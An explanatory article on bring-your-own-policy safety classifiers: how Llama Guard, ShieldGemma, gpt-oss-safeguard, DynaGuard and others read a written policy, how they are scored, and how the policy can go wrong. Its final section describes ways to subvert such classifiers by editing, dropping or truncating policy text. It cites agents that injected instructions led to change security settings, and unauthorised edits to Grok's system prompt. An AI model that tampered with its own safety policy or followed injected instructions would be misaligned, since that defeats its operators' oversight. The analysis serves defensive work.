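# Safety classifiers that take a custom policy, and what happens when the policy is wrong or tampered with

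## What is a bring-your-own-policy safety classifier?

A bring-your-own-policy safety classifier is a language model that reads a set of written rules and a piece of content, then reports whether the content breaks the rules. The organisation that deploys the classifier usually writes the rules and can change them without retraining the model. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, calls this design "bring-your-own-policy". Because the verdict depends on the rules as well as the content, anyone who can edit the rules has considerable influence over the verdict.

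These classifiers are a type of guard model, a language model that classifies prompts, responses or actions as allowed or not. A guard model runs alongside the system it protects and does not chat with users or carry out their tasks. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output guard reads the main model's answer before the user does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, stopping a bad prompt early avoids running the main model, while checking the output catches harmful answers to prompts that looked innocent. Some products screen only prompts or only answers. On a discussion forum, there may be no main model, and the classifier sorts what people post.

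### Fixed rules and supplied rules

A conventional safety classifier learns its rules from examples. Its developers settle on a fixed taxonomy, meaning a list of harm categories set in training, and people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under that list. Training then adjusts the model until its labels agree with theirs. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a classifier of this kind "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. In symbols,

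y = f(x),

where x is the content and y is the verdict. The rules are buried in f. If they change, someone has to label new examples and train the model again.

A policy-conditioned classifier takes the rules as a second input:

y = f(P, x).

Here P is the policy, the written rules, definitions and exceptions that the model receives each time it runs. The same trained model is used for every P. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, defines the task in almost the same way, with P as a list of natural-language rules. Its model returns a safe or unsafe label, the name of the rule that the content triggered and, if requested, its reasoning.

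Suppose someone posts a question online about how to sharpen a chef's knife and hold it while chopping onions. A cookery site, a children's site and a stamp-collecting forum each run the same classifier with its own policy. The table also includes a second post, in which the writer threatens a neighbour with the knife.

| Policy supplied | Rules that bear on knives | Correct verdict on the sharpening question | Correct verdict on the threat |
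|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery site | Kitchen knives allowed in connection with food; threats banned | Allowed | Violation |
| Children's site | No posts about handling blades of any kind; threats banned | Violation | Violation |
| Stamp-collecting forum | None (the policy bans only spam and advertising) | Allowed | Allowed |

The sharpening question gets two different verdicts with the same wording, and both are correct. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy in force. Its test set, built on that principle, has 2,000 cases made from 265 images, 262 of which appear both under a policy that permits them and under one that blocks them. The same principle applies to software agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recorded tool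 call that complies with one policy and violates another.

In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, a classifier that follows the stamp collectors' policy exactly will let the threat through, because the policy has no rule on weapons or threats. That verdict is correct, since *correct* means correct under P. Let y\*(P, x) stand for the right answer to the question "does x break P?". A perfect classifier satisfies f(P, x) = y\*(P, x) for every policy, including unreasonable ones. Now suppose the stamp collectors did mean to ban threats, but the line dropped out of the file. Their intended policy is P, but the classifier receives P′. It returns y\*(P′, x), the threat appears on the forum, and by this definition the classifier has made no mistake. Making it more accurate would not help, because the more reliably its verdicts follow the supplied text (its policy adherence), the more faithfully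 it reproduces any errors in that text.

Developers generally intend these classifiers to judge content only against the policy they are given. *SingGuard* notes that a risk the active policy does not cover may still be classified as safe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard model, likewise specifies that the model should consider only the categories it is given.

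In practice, the two kinds of classifier overlap. OpenAI's user guide lists Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies. But Artificial Analysis ran ShieldGemma as a bring-your-own-policy model with its own guideline, and Inan and colleagues reported some success in giving Llama Guard categories that were not in its training data. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a hybrid model with a default policy that operators can extend, narrow or supplement at runtime. For a deployer, which kind a classifier is called matters less than how much its verdicts change when the policy text changes.

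### Why deployers want it, and what it costs

Rules differ from one product to the next. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gives the examples of a human-resources chatbot that must not discriminate in hiring, a financial adviser that has to enforce regulatory disclaimers and an educational platform that filters by age. None of these fits neatly into a general list of harms. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a reviews site looking for fake reviews. The same material can also be fine on one service and harmful on another. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* contrasts a cybersecurity tool with a mental health platform. The guard model it covers takes its rules as yes-or-no questions. Rules also vary by region and age group, and OpenAI has published a ready-made set of policies for services that teenagers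 use.

A policy-conditioned classifier is also faster to update than a fixed one, because covering a new kind of abuse means editing a document rather than collecting examples and retraining. OpenAI uses an internal model related to gpt-oss-safeguard in this way, often starting a new product under strict policies and adjusting them as it learns what the risks are. Written rules are also easier to inspect than a boundary learned from examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, count this among the benefits, since a reviewer can trace a verdict to a particular rule.

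A model that reasons through a policy is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard at the task those labels cover. A model may also misapply the policy it is given. Zhang and colleagues gave models long policies and asked them to list every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall in their main test, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, where no rule depended on another.

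A less familiar drawback is that the policy becomes an input somebody has to trust. Changing the rules when y = f(x) requires access to the training data or the model itself, but when y = f(P, x), it only requires editing the policy text. Feng and colleagues make this assumption of trust explicit by putting a "trusted policy" in the system instruction and marking off the material under judgment as untrusted. The model cannot independently check that the policy it receives is the one its deployer meant to send.

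### Who is involved

Four parties are involved in a typical deployment. The *model developer* trains the classifier, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. A *hosting provider* may run it for others. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and Groq's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* are catalogue pages for hosted copies of the smaller version. The *operator* is the organisation or developer that deploys the classifier and normally writes its policy. In Groq's sample code, the policy is a block of text in the customer's own program. An operator that runs the model in-house also does the hosting provider's job. The *end user* writes the prompt or post that the classifier evaluates, and should have no say over the policy.

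A wrong policy can reach the classifier in three broad ways.

- **An attacker**, who has no authority over the policy but wants a particular verdict, finds a way to change the rules or to make other text pass for them.
- **A careless operator** has every right to set the policy and sets it badly, by forgetting a rule, say, or by writing an exception too broadly.
- **A compromised pipeline** alters or drops the text somewhere between the operator's document and the model. A break-in can do this, and so can an ordinary software fault.

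A policy with no rule on weapons could be a reasonable choice by stamp collectors, an oversight by a cookery site, or the result of someone deleting a line from a children's site's rules. The classifier may receive identical text in all three cases, so it may be unable to tell them apart.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly report how well guard models work with three numbers. Say the children's site receives 100 posts, of which 10 break its rule about blades. The classifier flags 8 posts, and 6 of those really do break the rule. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, 6 out of 8, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of violations caught, 6 out of 10, or 60%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

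F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be reasonably high to get a good F1. Feng and colleagues report an extreme case from testing Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model with a fixed taxonomy, on DynaBench, a set of 543 test cases that each come with user-written rules. The model received the rules as context but kept its own categories. Its precision was 100% and its recall 2.25%, meaning it caught 6 of 267 violations and raised no false alarms. Its F1 was 4.40%. Its accuracy was much higher, at 51.93%, because about half the cases broke no rule and the model passed them. These scores are weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard detects the harms it was trained on, because many of DynaBench's rules, according to Zhang and colleagues, resemble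 "Never use emojis", which no general list of harms would contain.

All three numbers depend on the policy used for scoring. If the 8 flagged posts from the children's site were all harmless questions about cooking, scoring the same flags against the cookery site's rules would make every one a false alarm, and precision would fall from 75% to zero. A high F1 therefore shows that the verdicts agree with the policy used in the test, but not that the policy was good.

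A high F1 score may not even show that the model used the policy. If half the items in a test set are violations, a classifier that blocks everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Song and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision model, which reached an F1 of 65.9 on one half of their benchmark. They also computed a *policy shift score*, which gives credit only when a model judges the same image correctly under both the original policy and the changed one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 2.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1, 57.8, but a policy shift score of 42.7, so a buyer who compared only the F1 scores would have picked the model that barely responded to the policy.

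### Does the classifier keep any judgment of its own?

Real policy-conditioned classifiers have a *trained prior*, a tendency learned in training to call certain content safe or unsafe regardless of the policy. Without it, a classifier that computed f(P, x) perfectly would always produce bad verdicts from a bad policy. The central question is how much the prior still affects verdicts when the policy is wrong, and whether anyone can rely on it.

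Li and colleagues ran two tests that gave conflicting evidence about how much classifiers rely on the policy they are given. When the first test removed the whole policy, the three models mostly defaulted to "safe", and F1 fell from between 26.9% and 56.6% to below 6%. This makes the models look almost entirely dependent on the policy. The second test took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy. The correct verdict was now "safe", as it is for the knife threat on the stamp-collecting forum. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of these cases, and in 82% when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-written rules, switched in only 36%.

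Li and colleagues treat the classifier's failure to change its verdict when a rule is removed as a defect. It is one for an operator who removed the rule on purpose, but an operator who lost the rule by accident might be glad that the content is still flagged. However, no written rule supports that flag, and the first test suggests that it may disappear if the rest of the policy is also removed.

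## How do Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard and later models read a policy?

A policy-conditioned classifier receives its policy as text in its prompt. Depending on the model, the policy comes before the content to be classified, partway through the prompt, or in a separate message. The models also learned from quite different training examples, which largely determine how much the policy text affects the verdict.

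### Llama Guard and its list of categories

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. The moderation services available at the time each enforced one fixed policy, as Inan and colleagues pointed out. Llama Guard's prompt has four parts, in this order:

1. A sentence that sets the task, including whether to judge the user's messages or the AI agent's replies.
2. The policy, a numbered list of harm categories. Each has a short description of what a message should not do and what it can do.
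3. The conversation.
4. Instructions on how to format the answer.

The four parts form a single block of text, with markers showing where the category list and the conversation begin and end. The model's answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for the third. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply violates the Criminal Planning category.

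"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit of text (often a word or part of a word) that a language model processes. The probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token can therefore be used as a score. An operator can flag everything that scores above 0.5, or choose a stricter or looser threshold.

Meta built Llama Guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general-purpose language model. To make the training data, Meta took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write replies. Meta's red team, the staff who probe its models for weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 prompt-and-reply pairs under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta used about three quarters of the pairs for training.

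Inan and colleagues varied the category list in some of Llama Guard's training examples, because the model could have learned to ignore the list if it had always contained the same six categories. In some examples, they removed a random number of the categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not simply memorise which number went with which harm.

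Let S be the set of categories listed in the prompt and V(x) the set of categories that content x violates. The rule that these examples teach is

verdict = unsafe if S and V(x) have at least one category in common, and safe otherwise.

Take a request for help planning a burglary, which violates only the Criminal Planning category. Training could present it in any of these forms:

| Categories listed in the prompt | Label the model learns to give |
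|---|---|
| All six | Unsafe, Criminal Planning |
| Criminal Planning and Sexual Content | Unsafe, Criminal Planning |
| All except Criminal Planning | Safe |

The request is identical in all three rows, and the red team would have marked it as a violation under the full list. In the last row, however, training rewards the answer "safe". This training example has the same gap as the stamp-collecting forum's policy, which was missing a rule. Meta wanted to weaken the model's trained prior so that operators could switch categories off. But the example doesn't show whether a category was removed on purpose, so the same training also teaches the model to pass harmful content when a category disappears by accident.

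Inan and colleagues' category-by-category tests are indirect evidence of how well this worked. For each test, they listed one category and counted everything else as safe, including content that violated a different category. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On user prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.927 for Criminal Planning and 0.692 for Sexual Content. A low score could mean the model missed violations or flagged harms that were not on the list. AUPRC also tends to be lower for rare categories, and Sexual Content had only 283 labelled prompts, against 3,915 for Criminal Planning.

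### Custom categories in Llama Guard

To use a custom taxonomy, an operator replaces the category list in the prompt. The new list can contain just names and descriptions (zero-shot prompting) or also include a few worked examples for each category (few-shot prompting). Inan and colleagues tried both on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation categories and released in 2022. Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when two to four examples per category were added. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856.

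These results are only weak evidence that the model follows a new policy. OpenAI's categories include sex, violence, hate and self-harm, all of which Llama Guard had already learned to detect. A model that ignored the new list would still have scored about 0.837.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test using rules outside the standard harm categories, such as a limit on the number of sentences in a reply. The test kept the 14 built-in categories of Llama Guard 3, a later version, and added a fifteenth called "Policy Violations", with the whole custom policy as its description. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1%, compared with an average of 72.1% on six ordinary safety benchmarks. The layout may have made the task unnecessarily hard, because it put a policy with dozens of rules into one entry at the end of a list. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that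 Llama Guard 3 adapts poorly to rules that are not about harm.

### What changed in Llama Guard 3 and 4

Llama Guard 3 kept the basic design and replaced the categories. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta aligned the model with 13 hazards listed by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and added a category for abuse of code interpreters. The model covers eight languages and can check a chatbot's calls to search and code tools. Its score is still the probability of the first token.

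Llama Guard 4 can judge images as well as text. Meta made it by cutting Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model, down to 12 billion parameters and fine-tuning it for safety classification, according to Replicate's *meta/llama-guard-4-12b*. Like earlier versions, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any violated categories.

Sources differ on whether Llama Guard counts as a bring-your-own-policy model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* directs developers to a helper function that inserts the standard categories into the prompt, and suggests using it as a template for custom ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a comparison of moderation methods, treats Llama Guard 4 as always applying its native policy, because Meta fine-tuned it on Meta's own taxonomy. These descriptions can both be true, since an operator can put any category in the prompt, but Meta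 trained the model only on the kinds of category in its own taxonomy.

### ShieldGemma and its score

ShieldGemma, which Google released in July 2024, takes one guideline at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, instead of a list of categories. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two prompt layouts. To judge a user's prompt, the model receives the prompt, then the guideline, then a question about whether the prompt violates it. To judge a chatbot's reply, it receives the user's prompt, the guideline, the reply, and then the same question about the reply. The guideline therefore comes after some or all of the content, whereas Llama Guard puts the policy before all of it.

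The instructions ask for an answer that begins with "Yes" or "No" and then explains itself step by step. In training, however, the output was only the single token "Yes" or "No", so the verdict has no reasoning behind it that an operator could read. The score comes from the relative probability of the two tokens:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of a token, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The settings T and α control how confident the scores look. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

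Suppose the cookery site uses a guideline against threats and someone posts the threat to a neighbour. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that the formula ignores. The log likelihoods are about −0.51 and −1.61, and the score is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.70. With α back at 0, raising T to 2 lowers it to about 0.63. Raising either setting moves scores towards 0.5, the score when the model gives both answers equal probability.

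*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how moderation models handle reclaimed slurs, used a threshold of 0.5. The threat counts as a violation at that threshold, but an operator who set it at 0.8 to reduce false alarms would let the threat through. The operator therefore controls the verdict through the threshold as well as the policy text, and a badly chosen threshold can let harmful content through even when every rule is right.

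Checking content against all six of ShieldGemma's harm types requires six guidelines, and Zeng and colleagues use the highest of the six scores as the overall result. In each check, the model must answer "No" to harmful content if the guideline covers a different harm. General-purpose models can get this wrong. When Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task, it classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since human raters gave 141 of the test examples more than one label.

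The training data was mostly synthetic. Google's team generated 100,000 prompts and replies with a language model, then another 20,000 chosen for variety or difficulty, and added 14,000 from an Anthropic dataset. They narrowed these down to 15,000, favouring examples on which an earlier Gemma model was unsure, and had three people rate each one. They used 10,500 to fine-tune versions of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight language model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.)

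Zeng and colleagues also tested ShieldGemma with guidelines it had not been trained on. For the 2022 moderation set, they replaced their own category definitions with OpenAI's. The 9-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for OpenAI's moderation service. These are "optimal" F1 scores, calculated at the threshold that gave the best result on the test set. An operator must choose a threshold in advance, so will probably get somewhat worse results.

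ShieldGemma's F1 was 38.2% on the custom rules that Hoover and colleagues used, which is low but nearly three times Llama Guard 3's score. ShieldGemma did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on the ordinary safety benchmarks, averaging 54.0% against 72.1%. Results on standard harms could therefore mislead an operator choosing a classifier for unusual rules. Google's successor, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), moderates images.

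### gpt-oss-safeguard and reasoning before the verdict

An operator using OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy in the system message, which normally carries a developer's standing instructions, and the content in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another. These separate messages and channels depend on harmony, OpenAI's format for structured prompts and replies, and the model will not work correctly without it, according to the model card on Hugging Face. OpenAI trained the model to rank instructions in the system message above those in the user message.

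Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort gives the model room to compare several parts of a policy but takes longer. This setting goes in the system message, along with the policy and the instructions for the output format, such as a bare 0 or 1, the name of the violated rule, or a verdict with a short rationale. Editing the system message can therefore change how long the model reasons and whether other software can read its answer, as well as which content breaks the rules.

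The method came from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly labeled content under a policy and received a reward when its labels matched the judgments of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a verdict. The company uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of its image and video generators as they work. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then reviews it.

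OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on the 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries to an open-source chatbot. The table lists each safeguard model before the general-purpose gpt-oss model OpenAI made it from.

| Model | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% |
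| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Safety training raised F1 by between 2.5 and 4.2 points, so the general-purpose models already had most of the ability. The larger safeguard model (117 billion parameters) did no better than the smaller one (21 billion). On the 2022 set, both scored less than a point above ShieldGemma, which does not reason and scored 82.1%. The comparison is rough because the policies differed and ShieldGemma's score used an optimal threshold, but reasoning does not seem to add much when the harms are familiar.

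Reasoning should help more with unfamiliar or complicated policies, which these two tests do not cover. OpenAI used its own safety policies for the 2022 set and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat. The results therefore show how well the model applies one suitable policy written by experts. Accuracy was much lower in a stricter test that used several policies at once.

OpenAI names two limitations: the model can be less accurate than a well-trained dedicated classifier, and it is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI filters content with smaller models first. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so that the user does not have to wait, and intervenes later if the content turns out to be unsafe.

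The technical report also cautions against relying too heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI did not directly train this text to be accurate or presentable, so it can contain invented material, including statements that do not match the policy the model was asked to apply. An operator checking a surprising verdict can look in the chain of thought for a misread or missing rule, but should compare it with the policy file before drawing conclusions.

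### OpenAI's advice on writing a policy

The user guide from OpenAI and ROOST recommends dividing a policy into four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A shortened policy for the children's site might look like this:

- **Instructions:** Return 1 if the post violates this policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Definitions:** A blade is a knife, razor or other tool with a sharp edge.
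- **Criteria:** A post violates the policy if it describes how to handle a blade. A post that only mentions one is safe.
- **Examples:** A question about sharpening a chef's knife is 1. A remark that the knives are in the kitchen drawer is 0.

A full policy would have four to six examples close to the boundary between safe and violating content. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. If two rules could conflict, the policy should state which one takes priority. Output instructions should appear near the top and again before the examples.

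Based on early testing, OpenAI's guide suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, and tells operators to experiment. The model can still give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but a policy that is too long may confuse it, and one that is too short may leave out necessary detail. Many organisations' written rules are far longer than 600 tokens, and someone condensing them can easily lose an exception or a whole rule.

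### DynaGuard and training on many policies

DynaGuard, which researchers at the University of Maryland and Capital One released in September 2025, takes a list of rules and a dialogue and returns "pass" or "fail". Operators can have it reason before answering, answer immediately, or answer and then add a short explanation.

To train it, Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench, which combines a large training set with the 543 test cases described earlier. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies. The rules include bans on giving discounts and requirements to mention a customer survey. Language models then wrote conversations in which a business's chatbot kept or broke the rules. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models are most reliable that way. A conversation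 failed if it broke any rule. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to predict the label y from the rules P and the dialogue x by minimising the average of

−log p(y | P, x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Since P varied so much between examples, the model could not rely on one fixed idea of what is unsafe. A third of the examples also included written reasoning. A second stage rewarded the model for good answers on another 11,000 examples. Half the training data came from ordinary safety datasets, which the researchers had converted into simple policies.

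DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench when it reasoned first and 72.5% when it answered immediately. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and DynaGuard-8B's base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 60.7%. In a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, training on DynaBench's varied rules helped the model apply new rules but did not replace training on examples of familiar harms. Trained only on safety data, the model scored an F1 of 33.3% on DynaBench and 79.6% on WildGuard, an ordinary safety benchmark. Trained only on DynaBench, it scored 75.4% on DynaBench and 68.0% on WildGuard.

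GuardReasoner-8B, a guard model trained to reason about standard harms, scored 22.0% on DynaBench when it reasoned before answering, compared with 51.1% when it answered directly. Its reasoning may have kept leading it back to the categories it had learned. DynaGuard was wrong in 73.4% of test cases that required outside factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that involved counting.

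When Li and colleagues deleted the rule that a conversation had broken, DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. In one step of Llama Guard's training, the same content appears again without the relevant rule and with its label changed to "safe". Hoover and colleagues describe no similar step for DynaGuard. A lack of such training may partly explain the low rate, although Li and colleagues' test does not establish the cause.

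### User-defined risks and decision models

IBM's Granite Guardian models now also let users describe a risk of their own in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model, according to Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*. The same paper introduces a structured file format for policies that operators can supply to Granite Guardian, with separate fields for what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. The format is meant to be readable by lawyers as well as software, and it supports version tracking so that auditors can follow changes.

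Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard takes an ordered list of policies and decides whether the content complies with or violates each one. It can reason about every policy, none of them, or only those it predicts will be difficult. Mistral's Shieldstral separates its input into three fields. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* puts the full policy in the first, a moderation question in the second and the post in the third.

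Another group of recent models, called "decision models", generates no text and returns scores for predefined answers. This makes them much faster than models that write a reply token by token. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category in a single pass. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), it joined ROOST's collection of open safety models in October 2026 and is fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a similar model later that month and described it as the most "policy-steerable" of its size.

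Baseten's catalogue page *PolicyLM-1B* describes an earlier, smaller version and shows that this speed can come with a tight limit on policy length. The input starts with a task description, followed by the category names with a line or two of rules for each, and then the content. The model calculates a probability at the position of each category. The policy and content share a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the 10,000-token policies that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle would not fit.

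PolicyLM-1B's thresholds also work differently from ShieldGemma's. With a custom policy, PolicyLM-1B produces compressed scores, and its default threshold is 0.115. A post that scores 0.2 for insults is therefore a violation by default, but an operator who assumed the usual 0.5 would let it pass.

According to Baseten's page, PolicyLM-1B also decides mostly from the content, without reading each clause closely, so changing a single rule may not change the verdict. The cookery site could probably use it to enforce a general ban on threats, but the children's site would take a risk by relying on one added line about blades. The page describes only the 1-billion-parameter version, and the newer model may follow small edits more reliably.

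| Model | Form and position of the policy | Output | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Numbered categories, before the conversation | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | None |
| ShieldGemma | One guideline, after the user's prompt | Score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | None |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written document in the system message | Format set by the operator | Before the verdict, with adjustable effort |
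| DynaGuard | List of rules, supplied with the dialogue | Pass or fail | Optional, before or after the verdict |
| AdaGuard | Ordered list of policies | Compliance or violation for each policy | Off, on or only for difficult policies |
| PolicyLM-1B | Category names with short rules, before the content | Score from 0 to 1 for each category | None |

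## Who can change the policy, and how can it go wrong on the way to the model?

A policy usually passes through several people and programs before a classifier reads it. At the children's site, for example, someone drafts the two rules, which ban threats and any post about handling blades, and the site stores them in a code repository, a database or a settings page. When a post arrives, the site's software fetches the rules, combines them with the post in a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model receives only the finished prompt, so a fault at any earlier step can make it apply the wrong rules even when it follows the prompt correctly.

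### The steps from author to verdict

The table shows a typical arrangement. In a small company, one developer may have all the access listed in the second column.

| Step | Who can usually change the text | What an honest mistake could do | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Policy staff, lawyers, developers | Leave out a rule or make an exception too broad | Add an exception that looks like ordinary policy |
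| Storage | Anyone with edit rights to the repository, database or settings page | Publish an old draft or another product's rules | Change the rules for every later verdict |
| Retrieval or templating | Engineers who maintain the search index or prompt template | Fetch the wrong passages or leave a field empty | Control which rules the model receives |
| Assembly | Engineers, and suppliers of the software that builds the prompt | Cut the policy to fit, or put it in the wrong message | Alter the rules while the stored copy stays intact |
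| Inference | The hosting provider, or the operator if it runs the model in-house | Run a different model or prompt format from the one the operator tested | Change the prompt or the verdict |

A mistake in the original policy document affects every later step, and comparing the prompt with that document will not reveal it. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) warn in *CourtGuard* that a system that strictly follows vague or overly broad rules could lead to automated censorship.

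Where the operator stores the policy determines how many people can edit it. When the policy is in the operator's program, as in Groq's sample code, only people who can change the code can change the rules. A settings page is more convenient but may be open to more staff, and increasingly to AI agents that do administrative work. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 legitimate tasks, each involving an untrusted file, message or other item containing a harmful instruction. On all three agent frameworks compared, attacks succeeded most often, on average, when the agent was configuring a system. The attacks often changed security-sensitive settings during work that the owner had authorised. A similar edit to a moderation policy could look routine in a change log, although the benchmark covers agents' settings in general and gives no estimate for classifier policies.

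Some operators have more rules than fit comfortably in a prompt, so their software retrieves only the relevant ones. CourtGuard, for example, splits the policy documents into overlapping passages and picks those closest in meaning to the response under review. One model then writes the case that the response breaks the rules, a second writes the defense, and a third gives the verdict. If the search misses a rule, none of the three models receives it. The response also helps determine which rules are retrieved, because the search starts from it.

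Suleymanov and colleagues found that CourtGuard was 84.0% accurate on JailJudge, a test set of attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, with one safety policy from MLCommons, and 88.7% accurate when they added OpenAI's usage policies. This comparison measures the benefit of wider coverage, but it doesn't show how often the search misses a rule that is already in the policy documents.

A simpler template error is to call Meta's helper function for Llama Guard without the operator's own list, which makes the program apply Meta's taxonomy instead. During assembly, a long post can also push the total over a length limit that the policy and content share, as in PolicyLM-1B. The problem is obvious if the software rejects the post, but if it trims the end of the policy instead, it may remove the last few rules without anyone noticing.

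### Malicious change, honest error and silent loss

In both malicious changes and honest errors, someone supplies the wrong rules. In silent loss, the operator approves the right text, but some of it never reaches the model. This is hard to find by rereading the policy because the stored document is still correct.

As of December 2026, no published account appears to describe a policy-conditioned classifier failing because someone altered or misconfigured its policy. Recent reports of moderation errors give other causes. According to Singh's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts*, Indian officials blamed Meta's wrongful removals in August 2026 on "static" keywords, though Meta says its systems consider context. In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), employees blamed automated tools that struggle with nuance. The lack of reported cases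 is weak evidence that policy failures are rare, since outsiders seldom know what policy a classifier received. The closest documented cases involve a chatbot, human moderators and an email agent.

In February 2025, an employee at Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. By that account, someone with write access made an honest mistake. Users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt.

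Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. Of these cases, this is the closest to a malicious change, although the lack of authorisation does not establish motive. In both incidents, editing the prompt changed how a live product behaved, as editing a classifier's policy would.

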